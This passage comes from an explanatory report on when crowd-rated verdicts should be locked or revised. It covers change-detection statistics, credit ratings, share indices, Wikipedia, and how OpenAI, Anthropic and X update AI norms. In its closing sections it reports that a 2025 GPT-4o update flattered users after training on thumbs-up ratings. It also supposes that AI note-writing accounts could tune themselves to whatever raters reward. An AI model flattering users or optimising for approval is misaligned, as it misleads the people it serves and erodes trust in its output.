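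The number of false alarms also grows with the number of verdicts. If a platform watched 40,000 locked notes, each with a support of 0.41, one false alarm per note every 14 years would mean almost 3,000 needless reopenings a year. At the same rate, a list of 200 norms would produce about 15 a year. In practice the platform would have fewer, since most notes lie further from the threshold.

#### When the levels are unknown

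This form of CUSUM requires both levels and the size of the error, and a platform knows none of them exactly. *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) gives a method that requires much less information. It starts a new confidence sequence with every reading and keeps all the old ones running. If support has not changed, the intervals should all contain the true value. When no value lies inside all of them, the method signals a change.

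This method also works when the platform knows only which levels are acceptable, here anything from 0.40 upwards. It signals as soon as any sequence, whenever it started, lies wholly below 0.40. Shekhar and Ramdas prove that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/α readings, which is at least 100 weeks when α is 0.01. If the readings matched the true support, a sequence that began at the fall to 0.37 would drop below 0.40 after six weeks. CUSUM takes three weeks, and this method is slower because it does not require the size of the fall to be specified in advance.

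Their guarantee limits how often false alarms happen, so there will probably be one eventually. A stricter version limits the chance of ever having a false alarm, but its delay grows with the age of the verdict. A norm locked for five years would reopen more slowly than one locked last month. That seems backwards, since older verdicts have had more time to go out of date.

Related methods give the platform a simple way to set its threshold. According to *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026), if the method signals when its total reaches A, the chance of a false alarm within *m* readings is at most m/A. To limit this chance to about 5% over a year of weekly readings, the platform would set A to roughly 1,000. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, give similar false-alarm limits for the average of any bounded measurement, such as a rating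 between 0 and 1, without assuming that successive measurements are independent.

### Where the example is unrealistic

Few notes get enough ratings to keep the weekly error at 0.02. In the earlier two-group example, a score would need about 210 independent ratings a week to be that accurate, and the average note on X has about 84 ratings in total. Most of those come in the first days, so later readings would be less accurate than early ones. A survey organisation that recruited several hundred people a week could reach this accuracy, but a voluntary programme would reach it only for its most popular notes.

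The example also computes each weekly score from new ratings only, whereas X scores all the ratings on a note together. X's scores therefore become steadier as ratings accumulate, and a real note near the threshold would flip much less than 22 times a year. They also respond more slowly, like the average that needed 18 weeks to fall below 0.40. Scheduled re-scoring avoids this slow response only if the platform discards ratings from before the last review or gives them less weight.

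The assumption of independent errors matters most. In practice the same active people rate week after week, so if they are unrepresentative in March, they will probably still be so in May. Suppose that half of the variance of the weekly error comes from a shared component that stays the same for a whole quarter. The total error of each reading is still 0.02, but averaging no longer removes the shared part:

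| Rule, with support at 0.41 | Independent errors | Half of the variance shared within a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly reading, no buffer: flips a year | 22 | 16 |
| Lock after two weeks: chance of a wrong status | 24% | 28% |
| Quarterly average: chance of a wrong status | 3.6% | 25% |
| Quarterly average: flips a year | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The weekly status looks steadier because successive readings share an error. The quarterly review loses most of its accuracy advantage over the two-week lock, although the next review can still correct a wrong status. If the shared error never changed, the status would hardly ever flip and could stay wrong indefinitely.

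Election polls have the same problem on a smaller scale. The blog post *survey statistics total margin of error ii* (2026) reports a study of polls from 1998 to 2014 in which the total error was about twice what the published margins implied. It also quotes a commenter who warns against applying that factor elsewhere. He says small surveys with carefully chosen random samples tend to have a smaller total error than very large surveys of people who were not chosen at random. Crowd raters are not chosen at random either, so a margin of error calculated from the number of ratings is probably much too narrow.

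A change detector can't correct for this either. If a new group of raters arrives and likes the note less, CUSUM will reopen the verdict just as it would if the public had changed its mind. To tell the two cases apart, the platform would have to know who the raters are or ask a random sample of people after each alarm.

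## What do credit ratings, share indices and Wikipedia show about slow revision?

Credit-rating agencies, share-index providers and Wikipedia have long had to balance changing their verdicts too often against changing them too late. Rating agencies change a rating only when the evidence has changed a lot. Index providers revise on fixed dates and let existing members stay if they fall slightly short of the entry threshold. Any Wikipedia editor can reopen a question but is expected to bring a new argument. The evidence on how well these practices work is strong for credit ratings, thinner for indices and mostly anecdotal for Wikipedia.

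### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to fail to repay its debts. Moody's, one of the largest agencies, uses a scale of 21 steps, called notches, from Aaa down to C. Ratings of Baa3 and above count as investment grade, and lower ones as speculative grade. Some funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds, so their managers have to sell any bond that is downgraded to speculative grade.

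Moody's changes ratings slowly for this reason, according to its report *Analyzing the Tradeoff Between Ratings Accuracy and Stability* (Cantor and Mann, 2006). If ratings moved up and down every day, managers would have to sell and buy back the same bonds and pay trading costs each time. Some loan contracts also let a lender demand repayment or better terms after a downgrade. An agency cannot undo these effects by reversing the rating change a month later.

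Cantor and Mann compared Moody's ratings with much faster ratings calculated from each company's share price and debts. Their data covered 2,820 companies from January 1999 to December 2005, 299 of which defaulted. They measured stability as the share of ratings that stayed the same for a year. They measured accuracy with a ratio that is 0% for a ranking no better than chance and 100% for one that places every defaulting company below every surviving one.

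The share-price ratings changed 18 times for every change by Moody's. Their accuracy ratio was about 84%, against just over 80% for Moody's, but only 13.7% of them lasted a year unchanged, compared with just over 78% of Moody's ratings. Moody's therefore gave up about four points of accuracy for far steadier ratings.

Cantor and Mann then slowed the share-price ratings down artificially. They let a published rating change only when:

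gap^a × months^(1 − a) ≥ b

The gap is the number of notches between the published rating and the current share-price rating, and "months" is how many months the gap has stayed in the same direction. The threshold is *b*, and *a* sets how much the size of the gap counts relative to its duration. A three-notch gap that has lasted four months scores 3 if only size counts (a = 1), 4 if only duration counts (a = 0) and about 3.5 if both count equally.

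The rule that used only the size of the gap did best, giving steadier ratings than the other rules at any level of accuracy they reached. To match the stability of Moody's ratings, it had to ignore any gap smaller than five notches. A company rated A2 would therefore keep that rating until its share price implied Ba1, which is speculative grade. At that threshold, Moody's own ratings were slightly more accurate than the share-price ratings.

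This result seems to support using a wide buffer rather than waiting for several readings in a row, but it probably does not apply to crowd ratings. A share price combines the judgements of many traders, so a large gap usually reflects real news, whereas a large change in a note's score may only mean that the note has few ratings.

#### The size of the gap and of the correction

Altman and Rijken (2005), in *The effects of rating through the cycle on rating stability, rating timeliness*, used ratings from 1981 to 2001 to work out the rule for changing ratings at Standard & Poor's (S&P), another large agency. They built a model that predicts a company's rating from six facts, including its size, profits and the market value of its shares. They then looked for the rule that would make the model's ratings change in the same way as the real ones.

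Under the rule that matched best, the agency acts once the gap reaches 1.8 notches. It then closes 70% of the gap when it downgrades a company and 60% when it upgrades one.

Suppose a company's finances worsen until its rating is 2 notches too high. The agency lowers the rating by 1.4 notches, which leaves it 0.6 notches too high. (Real ratings move in whole notches, so these figures describe averages.) A further decline of 1.2 notches would bring a second downgrade, but the company would have to improve by 2.4 notches to earn an upgrade. This asymmetry makes reversals rare but also makes the next change predictable. Between the second and eighth quarters after a downgrade, the average rating fell by another 0.3 notches. Investors who see the first cut therefore have reason to think the new rating is still too high.

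Altman and Rijken compared versions of the model to find out how much each part of the agency's method contributes:

| How the rating is made | Chance of a change in a quarter | One-year accuracy ratio compared with S&P's |
|---|---|---|
| Default risk over six years, updated at once | 33% | 6 points higher |
| Long-term risk only, updated at once | 27% | 2 points higher |
| Long-term risk only, with the 1.8-notch trigger and partial correction | 5.4% | 2 points lower |
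| S&P's actual ratings | 5.6% | – |

The trigger and the partial correction removed four fifths of the changes and lowered accuracy by four points. S&P's analysts, who also see private information, regained two of those points. Over six years S&P's ratings were about one point more accurate than the model in the first row, so the slow method suits long-term lenders better than short-term ones.

The agency's ratings also lagged behind a model of one-year default risk, by about seven months for downgrades and more than nine months for upgrades. Altman and Rijken estimated that the whole method makes rating changes 7.4 times less likely than under that model, mostly because of the trigger and the partial correction. That estimate is uncertain, because *The Impact of the Rating Agencies’ Through‐the‐cycle Methodology on Rating Dynamics* (Altman and Rijken, 2005) put the factor at 3.5 and found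 that the focus on long-term risk contributed just as much.

#### Missed defaults and the agencies' reply

Critics object that slow ratings leave failing companies rated too high, and the first of these studies partly supports them. Among the companies in S&P's lowest rating group, 54% defaulted within three years. When the one-year model picked the same number of companies for its lowest group, 69% defaulted, so S&P had left more of the failing companies in higher groups. But S&P did better at the top of the scale. Only 0.31% of its investment-grade companies defaulted within three years, against 0.51% of the model's, and investment grade is where most rules on bond holdings apply.

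Kiff, Kisser and Schumacher (2013), in *Rating Through-the-Cycle*, found that slow ratings are steadier at first but then tend to fall sharply, and that they predict defaults less well. Kiff and Kisser (2018), also in *Rating Through-the-Cycle*, were more cautious, calling it an open empirical question whether stability makes ratings less accurate.

Investors have complained too. Altman and Rijken cite a 1998 survey in which 70% of investors wanted ratings to reflect recent changes in risk even if those changes were likely to reverse within a year. In January 2002 Moody's said it was considering shorter reviews and downgrades of several notches at once. It held more than 35 meetings with investors, borrowers and regulators, concluded that they wanted stability, and dropped the idea. Another survey from around then found that investors were dissatisfied with how slowly ratings changed. Moody's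 may have reached a different conclusion because it also consulted borrowers, who dislike downgrades and pay Moody's for their ratings.

The agencies' main reply is that quick reversals harm the people who rely on ratings. They also argue that prompt downgrades could deepen a financial crisis by making many funds sell at once. Moody's adds that it gives earlier warnings by attaching an outlook to a rating that may rise or fall, and by putting a borrower on a watchlist while it reviews the rating. Cantor and Mann found that if investors treat a negative outlook as one notch down and a review for downgrade as two, accuracy rises and stability falls only modestly.

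A credit rating agency decides when to reopen a rating, and it wants evidence that the change in the borrower's finances will last. But nobody can tell at first whether a decline is temporary, so a company may default while the agency waits to find out.

### Share indices

A share index is a list of companies whose combined value investors use to follow a market. FTSE Russell publishes the Russell 1000, which covers roughly the 1,000 largest US companies, and the Russell 2000, which covers the next 2,000. Index funds hold the shares on an index's list, so they have to trade whenever a company joins or leaves. When a company moves back and forth between two lists, the repeated trading costs the funds' investors money.

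Providers such as FTSE Russell and MSCI limit these costs by revising their lists on fixed dates, a process called reconstitution, and by using buffer zones. FTSE Russell's *Russell US Equity Indexes* (2026) sets the dates as the fourth Friday in June and the second Friday in December. The first December reconstitution under this schedule is due this year, and Yoshimoto and Brantley (2026), in *Insights from the November 2025 Russell US Indexes parallel run*, give the timetable:

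1. On 30 October, FTSE Russell takes the market values that will decide the ranking.
2. On 13 November, it sends clients the provisional lists.
3. From 16 to 27 November, clients can query the data.
4. On 30 November, a lock-down period begins.
5. On 14 December, the new lists take effect.

The new lists will therefore use six-week-old values. FTSE Russell adds newly listed companies every quarter and adjusts for mergers, but it doesn't act on share price changes until the next ranking.

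#### How the buffer works

FTSE Russell ranks the companies by market value and works out a percentile for each, which is the share of the whole market's value held by that company and all the larger ones. It then draws a band of 2.5 percentage points on either side of the 1,000th company. A company inside the band stays in its present index. In FTSE Russell's example, which uses invented companies, the 1,000th company is at 89.99%, so the band runs from 87.49% to 92.49%. Six companies near the boundary are on the wrong side of it:

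| Rank | Company | Percentile | Present index | New index without the band | New index with the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 996 | ABC company | 85.54% | Russell 2000 | Russell 1000 | Russell 1000 |
| 998 | PYK Shipping | 87.79% | Russell 2000 | Russell 1000 | Russell 2000 |
| 999 | Z Technology | 88.89% | Russell 2000 | Russell 1000 | Russell 2000 |
| 1,000 | RE Trust | 89.99% | Russell 2000 | Russell 1000 | Russell 2000 |
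| 1,001 | Foods Inc. | 91.08% | Russell 1000 | Russell 2000 | Russell 1000 |
| 1,003 | RYT Inc. | 93.20% | Russell 1000 | Russell 2000 | Russell 2000 |

Without the band all six would move, and with it only two do.

The real band is wide. In the trial that Yoshimoto and Brantley describe, the smallest company in the Russell 1000 was worth $2.3 billion and the largest in the Russell 2000 was worth $8.6 billion, so a company worth $5 billion could be in either index, depending on where it was before. On X, a buffer of 0.01 makes few notes depend on their history in this way. FTSE Russell accepts much more of this dependence to save trading costs. But it has no band at the bottom of the Russell 3000, which combines the two indices, so a company that falls below that line drops out of all three.

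The boundary also moves. Mondo Visione's *FTSE Russell Begins June 2026 Semi-Annual Russell US Indexes Reconstitution* (2026) reports that it rose by 24% to $5.7 billion. A company worth a steady $5 billion was above the boundary a year earlier and is now below it. The same thing happens to a note when X refits its model and other people's ratings lower its score.

#### What the rules did to turnover

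Turnover is the share of an index that changes at a review. FTSE Russell says its rule changes since 2003, including the band, have helped manage the turnover of the Russell 2000. The band's own effect is hard to isolate because calmer markets were also reducing turnover when FTSE Russell's predecessor first used it in 2007, as InvestmentNews' *Slim pickings for Russell 2000 arbitrageurs* (2007) reported.

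There is better evidence on how often to revise. Yoshimoto (2025), in *Russell US Indexes*, estimated what turnover would have been from December 2021 to July 2024 if FTSE Russell had rebuilt its indices twice a year instead of once. For the Russell 2000, turnover at the June and December reviews would have averaged about 24% a year instead of 21%, so doubling the number of full reviews would have raised turnover by only about a seventh. A company that crosses the boundary and stays there changes index once under either schedule, so only companies that cross and return add trades.

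Checking the invented note's average more often produced far more flips, probably because that rule had no buffer and the score contained random error. FTSE Russell, by contrast, gets a market value directly from a price.

#### Why one review a year stopped working

FTSE Russell's predecessor rebuilt the indices quarterly from 1984, twice a year from 1987 and once a year from 1989. Trading came to be concentrated around the annual date. At the close of the June 2024 reconstitution, investors traded $219.6 billion of shares on the two main US exchanges, compared with $76 billion in 2017. Some traders began preparing in January. They could estimate which companies would move between indices and buy those shares before the index funds had to.

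Some evidence suggests that investors would have been better off with no revision at all. *Long-Term Impact of Russell 2000 Index Rebalancing* (Cai and Houge, 2008) compared the Russell 2000 with a portfolio that bought its members and then never changed. From 1979 to 2004, the unchanged portfolio beat the index by an average of 2.22% over one year and 17.29% over five. However, a frozen list soon stops measuring small companies. According to *Four Decades of Russell US Indexes Reconstitution* (Yoshimoto, 2024), Nvidia joined the Russell 2000 in June 1999 and moved to the Russell 1000 a year later. Nvidia is now the largest company in the US market, and a Russell 2000 frozen in June 1999 would still contain it.

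FTSE Russell changed the schedule slowly. It consulted users in late 2023, announced the plan in January 2025 and ran the new process alongside the old one that November. It then moved the second date from November to December after market feedback.

A company that is in an index or might join it can appeal against a FTSE Russell decision. So can a national organisation or a group of at least ten professional users from different organisations, but not a single investor. FTSE Russell also has a procedure for recalculating an index when someone finds an inaccuracy.

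### Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors settle disputes by consensus, and under their policy consensus can change. Editors drafting this rule on a discussion page wrote that anyone may propose a change, especially with arguments or circumstances not considered before, but that raising a subject again soon after a consensus can be disruptive. The case for reopening a question is therefore stronger if time has passed and there is something new to say.

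In everyday disputes over an article's text, an editor whose change is undone should, under the policy, look for a compromise and, if that also fails, open a discussion on the article's talk page. Wikipedia forbids repeatedly undoing other editors' changes, which it calls edit warring, but editors may keep removing vandalism and certain other material, such as some claims about living people.

One stronger tool for a continuing dispute is page protection, which lets an administrator stop some or all other editors from changing a page for a time. Editors can still argue on the talk page. X's lock is similar in that people can still rate a locked note.

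In a moratorium, participants instead agree not to raise a particular question, such as an article's title, for a set number of months. Meanwhile, anyone can edit the rest of the article. The question reopens when the moratorium ends, even if nobody has found new evidence, whereas a status locked on X has no set date for reopening.

The system's main weakness is that large revisions are difficult. A contributor to The Signpost (2026), a newspaper run by Wikipedia volunteers, offers a rule of thumb that editors can often add rules for new cases but find it very hard to agree to rethink existing ones, "not because the current policies are so good". The contributor is drawing on experience in the Dutch community and is unsure how far it applies elsewhere. The pattern is plausible, though, because editors can add a rule by agreeing about one new case. To replace a rule, they have to persuade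 the people who are content with it, and the old rule usually stands if they fail.

If a rule requires a new argument, someone also has to judge whether an argument is new. Wikipedia's editors can do that because people explain their views in a discussion. A rating on X comes with at most a few ticked reasons, so a platform that wanted to apply the same test would have to ask raters for more detail.

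### What carries over to opinion ratings

Moody's and FTSE Russell revise slowly because other people make expensive decisions based on their ratings and indices. This is a weak reason to revise notes on X slowly, since a reader loses little when a note disappears. It is a stronger reason to revise a norm slowly once a developer has built it into an AI system and tested it.

Crowd-rating platforms could easily adopt the outlook used in credit ratings. A platform could mark a verdict as under review while leaving it in force, which would warn readers without changing the verdict. Partial correction would not work for notes, because a platform cannot show 70% of a note. It could work for a norm that has degrees, such as how much detail a chatbot gives on a disputed subject.

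A rating platform could follow index providers in publishing provisional results and inviting queries, but it would have to close the count first and accept only objections about errors or rule-breaking. Clients who query FTSE Russell's lists in November cannot change the October prices the lists are based on. Publishing a provisional verdict while people could still rate would show campaigners where a few more votes would matter.

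The biggest difference from AI norms is that credit ratings and index rankings can be checked against defaults and market data. Cantor and Mann could measure how much accuracy Moody's had given up because 299 companies in their data defaulted. A company's index rank on a given day follows from its share price and number of shares. No comparable event shows that a norm on how a chatbot should discuss abortion is wrong. Researchers can only ask more people, and the answer depends on whom they ask and how they word the question.

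A platform that collects ratings on norms can therefore count its flips exactly, but it can only estimate how far its verdicts have drifted from public opinion. It may then judge its rules mainly by the number of flips, and keep adding delay and wider buffers because each addition lowers that number. Moody's had a reason not to revise too slowly, since its reputation suffered when companies with high ratings defaulted. A norm that most people no longer support could stay in force for years without a similar event to damage the platform's reputation.

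Even a default is not a fully independent check on a rating. Cantor and Mann point out that a downgrade can make it so hard for a company to borrow that it defaults, so a rating can help bring about the outcome it predicts. Norms may have a similar effect on opinion. If a chatbot follows a norm for a year, a higher rating for that norm at the next review might show only that users have got used to it. To detect this, researchers would need ratings from people who had not used the chatbot.

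## How do AI developers now revise norms drawn from public input?

AI developers decide when to revise their models' norms and whether to follow public input. OpenAI and Anthropic have collected that input in separate rounds of about 1,000 people, and neither has scheduled another. Crowds rate AI output continuously on X, where AI systems now write some of the Community Notes. Those ratings determine which notes appear and sometimes lead to a new draft, but they don't change the rules the AI follows.

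### Anthropic's experiment of 2023

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot, a list of principles for training it. The experiment, called *Collective Constitutional AI*, ran on Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

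Polis groups people who vote alike, and here it found two groups. The researchers kept statements that both groups supported, scoring each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. A statement with 90% support in one group and 30% in the other scores 0.27, while one with 60% support in each scores 0.36, although the average support is the same. Like X's bridging algorithm, the score favors agreement across groups, but the voting closed before the researchers wrote the constitution.

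About half of the public's constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic had written. Anthropic trained a test model on the public version and kept using its own for its products. It later added one principle from the experiment, about being accessible to people with disabilities.

Anthropic still uses a written constitution to guide its models, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes. Anthropic's staff wrote the January 2026 version with comments from outside experts. The company expects to revise it but has not set dates for revisions or made them depend on a new public vote.

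The Collective Intelligence Project also runs Global Dialogues, a survey about AI that it repeats with roughly 1,000 people from dozens of countries. Repeating the survey can show whether opinion has changed. The results are advisory, so a developer can leave its norms unchanged.

### OpenAI's survey of 2025

OpenAI sets out its norms in the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. It released a first draft on 8 May 2024 (OpenAI, *Introducing the Model Spec*, 2024). By February 2025, it was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people to prepare for much broader public input (OpenAI, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025).

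OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the next round, which also had about 1,000 participants. They lived in 19 countries, with a third in the United States, and all could read English. They did not have to read the Spec. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which opinions differ, and explained each ranking. OpenAI chose the prompts, generated three of the answers to cover a range of opinions, and took the fourth from its model GPT-4o.

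OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers by applying the Spec. People agreed with this ranker about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted pairs, a typical participant ordered about five of the six possible pairs of four answers the same way as the ranker, while a random ranking would match on three on average. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

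OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In the first, a reasoning model suggested changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the crowd's. In the second, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as that participants would want the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. But one researcher could not read all the responses from a much larger crowd.

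The automated method shares a weakness with X's scoring, where a refit can change a note's score without any new ratings. A different ranker may interpret the same sentence of the Spec differently, so the measured gap between the Spec and the public's views can grow or shrink when neither has changed.

#### Who decided

OpenAI's staff made the final decisions in an internal review. They weighed the crowd's preferences against safety policy, other planned changes and risks that a single conversation does not reveal. OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules with more authority in the Spec.

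According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a summary of the announcement, OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Participants also supported more tailored political content, which OpenAI rejected because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. OpenAI postponed allowing erotica for consenting adults until it had done more research.

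There is a reasonable case for this review, because someone who ranks four answers to one prompt cannot judge what would happen if a campaign made the same request a million times. But OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, so the participants never approved the result.

A change in opinion would also be hard to detect with the survey. OpenAI warns that the scoring criteria that survey participants wrote for its CoVal dataset depend on the prompts, the population and the way answers are combined. A second round in 2027 could therefore differ from the first even if opinion had not changed. To rule out other causes, OpenAI would have to keep the prompts, the recruitment and the ranker the same.

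### How often the Model Spec changes

The first four updates in this table come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The fifth comes from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), an aggregator's copy of the same notes.

| Date | Main changes | Days since the previous update listed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | New levels of authority, rules for AI agents, improvements from the public survey | – |
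| 27 October 2025 | Signs of delusion or mania, users' ties to other people | 45 |
| 18 December 2025 | Principles for users under 18 | 52 |
| 18 August 2026 | Relationships with teenagers, false premises, the model's limits | 243 |
| 29 October 2026 | Reorganisation around five values, removal of most detailed style guidance | 72 |

The gaps range from about six weeks to eight months, so OpenAI does not follow a timetable. OpenAI credits the public survey only in the September 2025 entry.

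OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives four usual reasons for an update: public feedback, problems that staff find, changes in company policy, and new products or capabilities. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and people from several departments approve the final text. The company wants the Spec to evolve "without turning into an unstable moving target", but it sets no rule to ensure this, such as a minimum time before the same passage can change again.

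The October 2026 update, which OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, looks like the largest change in the table. But Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. Many of the edits only reword or move existing passages.

Some revisions change how much force a rule has. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the rule on controlling and disclosing an action's side effects is now a user-level principle. Under the Spec's order of authority, a user can override such a principle with an explicit instruction. A developer can therefore weaken or strengthen a norm while leaving most of its wording alone, and a reader who compares only the wording could miss the change.

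OpenAI removed most of the style guidance. Infobae reports that the company did so because it thinks a model's style should adapt to each user's preferences. Letting users choose how formal or brief the answers are is one way to avoid an oscillating norm, because no crowd has to settle the question. It would work less well for political persuasion, because one user's choice affects the people who receive the messages.

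### What a changed norm costs

Suppose OpenAI decides that its chatbot should start laying out the main positions on abortion instead of declining to answer. The new rule might take one sentence and an example. Staff also have to check that it is consistent with the Spec's other rules, and reviewers in several departments have to agree to it.

Revising OpenAI's Model Spec does not by itself change how its models behave. OpenAI writes most of the Spec to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead of what its models currently do. It says they still depart from the Spec because training may lag behind the text, may teach something unintended, and can never cover every situation. OpenAI said that its models did not yet fully reflect the October 2026 version.

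Developers sometimes change a model's behaviour before they revise its written norms. OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress, and extended the Spec's guidance on mental health on 27 October. Developers can also change behaviour without retraining by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. OpenAI did this in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational.

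If training takes three months, a change made to a norm in March and reversed in May may never reach the model. Or the model may start following the March version in June, after the developer has abandoned it. Frequent revisions would then make the public text a worse guide to what the chatbot does.

#### Testing and side effects

A new norm also needs new tests. OpenAI has published Model Spec Evals, a small set of scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible. OpenAI used it to compare models over time and found broad improvement, but a small part of that came from judging older models by newer policies. Each change to a norm therefore makes it slightly harder to compare models from before and after it.

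Training can also change behaviour unintentionally. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model after less than a week. OpenAI had meant the update to improve the length of the model's answers, but its monitoring tools found that more answers triggered content flags.

#### Users of the old behaviour

People may have built habits or products around the way a model behaves. OpenAI usually gives notice before it removes a model from ChatGPT. It gave 15 days for GPT-4o, 30 for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3. These removals did not affect the API that software developers use. The release notes give no such notice period for updates to the Spec, and no dates for when each new rule will reach the models. A user may therefore find that the chatbot answers a question differently without knowing which change caused it.

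### AI note writers on X

X's public data have included notes by AI accounts since September 2025. Purnell counted 24 active AI accounts, which wrote 31,464 notes by March 2026, or 7.4% of all notes in that period. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes, compared with 8.9% of the notes written by people.

Of the AI notes with a final verdict, 88.8% were rated Helpful, against 68.5% of human notes. Purnell treats this gap as a sign of quality, but it accounts for less than half of the difference in display rates. His totals imply that about 20% of the AI notes had a verdict, compared with 13% of the human notes. An AI account may get more verdicts partly because it chooses posts that attract more raters. In addition, AI accounts can write notes only on posts they classify as misleading, whereas 18% of human notes defended the post.

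These ratings filter the output of AI systems. Whoever runs an account can study which notes succeed and adjust the system, and might automate this. X has not published who the operators are or which models they use, so outsiders can't rule out such automation.

### Collaborative notes

In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes, which an AI drafts and then rewrites after human feedback. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied all of them up to 5 May 2026: 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts. The process has four steps:

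1. A contributor with a strong record flags a post, and Grok, the AI model on X, drafts a note.
2. Automatic checks reject drafts that are spam, not in English or probably inaccurate. The system can retry up to ten times.
3. Contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes. X scores it once it has five ratings.
4. The system decides whether to write a new version. It considers whether the story has changed, whether to adopt any suggestions, and whether the new text would differ enough from the old.

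The system sets a very high bar for replacing a Helpful version, unless that version proves inaccurate. A Not Helpful version is much easier to replace.

Collaborative notes rarely reach the public. De and colleagues compared them with other notes from the same months:

| Written by | Share that became Helpful | Average number of raters | Median number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9.0% | 75.6 | 23 |
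| AI accounts | 14.1% | 33.1 | 12 |
| AI with human feedback | 1.8% | 25.7 | 5 |

The share of posts that get a note may be higher than 1.8%. If that figure counts every version of a note separately, about 345 versions became Helpful, and they could cover at most 3.3% of the posts. That is still low, but these posts may be harder cases, since 76.5% had no other proposed note. The median of five raters covers all versions of a note together, so many versions probably had too few ratings for a score.

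#### Does feedback improve the notes?

De and colleagues found that both the last and the best versions scored significantly higher than the first, and that notes with more versions improved more. The comparison with the best version is weak evidence, because the highest of several noisy scores will usually exceed the first even if the text never improves. Low first scores also tend to rise by chance. A draft that scored 0.1 lower gained about 0.07 more at the next version, which could reflect better text, chance or both.

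The raters also change between versions. Only 40.9% of those who rated a first version also rated the second, and 21.7% rated the fifth, so a higher score may come from better text or from more favorable raters. De and colleagues propose using the people who rated both versions to estimate how everyone else would respond to the new one. Suppose 20 people rated the first version, 8 of them rated the second, and "helpful" ratings among those 8 rose from 4 to 6. X could expect a similar rise among the other 12. The estimate would be wrong if most of the 8 had suggested the changes, because they would be more likely to approve of them.

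The feedback comes from a narrow group. Raters of collaborative notes had given 936 ratings on average, compared with 252 for raters of other notes, and held more polarised viewpoints. About 83% of them had already earned the right to write notes.

The most relevant finding for AI norms is which types of feedback the system adopts. It adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticised a note's sources and 31.3% of editorial ones, but only 1.2% of those based on moral or personal values. This makes sense for a fact-checking note, but a norm about how a chatbot should discuss abortion is mostly a question of values, so it would depend on the kind of public input this system almost never uses. Grok decides which suggestions to adopt, and the crowd judges only the result.

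#### A verdict on one version

When the system adopts a suggestion, it publishes the new text as a separate note with its own identifier, so each status applies to only one version. If the first draft was Helpful and the second has four ratings, the second has the status Needs More Ratings. This prevents a locked status from carrying over to text that nobody has rated, but each version has to gather its ratings from the beginning.

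According to De and colleagues, a note's status locks after two weeks without changes. A new version therefore seems to get another two weeks, which would allow a question to be reopened when the story changes, even if the ordinary lock would have closed it. Unlike X's other safeguards, this one depends on why a revision might be needed as well as on scores and dates.

The 80% agreement that OpenAI measured in 2025 applies to the Model Spec as it then stood. Many passages have since changed only in wording, and it is reasonable to assume that people's views of those still hold. That assumption is weaker where OpenAI has added a section or changed a rule's authority. OpenAI has invited comments on the October 2026 version, but comments from people who choose to respond cannot replace a new sample.

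### Do ratings change any model's norms automatically?

No developer is known to let rolling ratings change its model's norms automatically. OpenAI's staff review every proposed change to the Spec, and Anthropic's staff decide what goes into its constitution. On X, ratings can lead to a new version of a collaborative note, but they do not change Grok's general instructions. Oscillating AI norms have therefore been predicted but not observed. The prediction is based on how notes behave on X and on calculations like those for the invented note.

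User ratings have affected a model's behaviour in training, however. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users. OpenAI later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have played a part. The Spec already told models not to flatter people, so the model's behaviour changed without any change to the norm. The ratings also pushed in one direction until staff intervened. If staff didn't intervene, the first problem might be a steady drift towards whatever pleases raters, with oscillation only where opinion is almost evenly divided.

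## How would locking and re-scoring work for an AI system's norms?

No developer has published rules for when its AI system's norms lock or are re-scored. X's rules for notes are a starting point, but norms differ from notes in ways that call for different rules.

### How a norm differs from a note

A developer can wait much longer than X does before acting on a verdict. Most posts get little attention after a few days, but a norm may be in use for years, so a month's delay takes away little of its usefulness.

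Norms have no equivalent of Needs More Ratings, because a post can do without a note but a chatbot has to respond somehow when a user asks for its opinion on abortion. If the developer has no norm for that case, the response depends on whatever the model picked up in training. The rule therefore has to choose among several versions of a norm, with one as the default.

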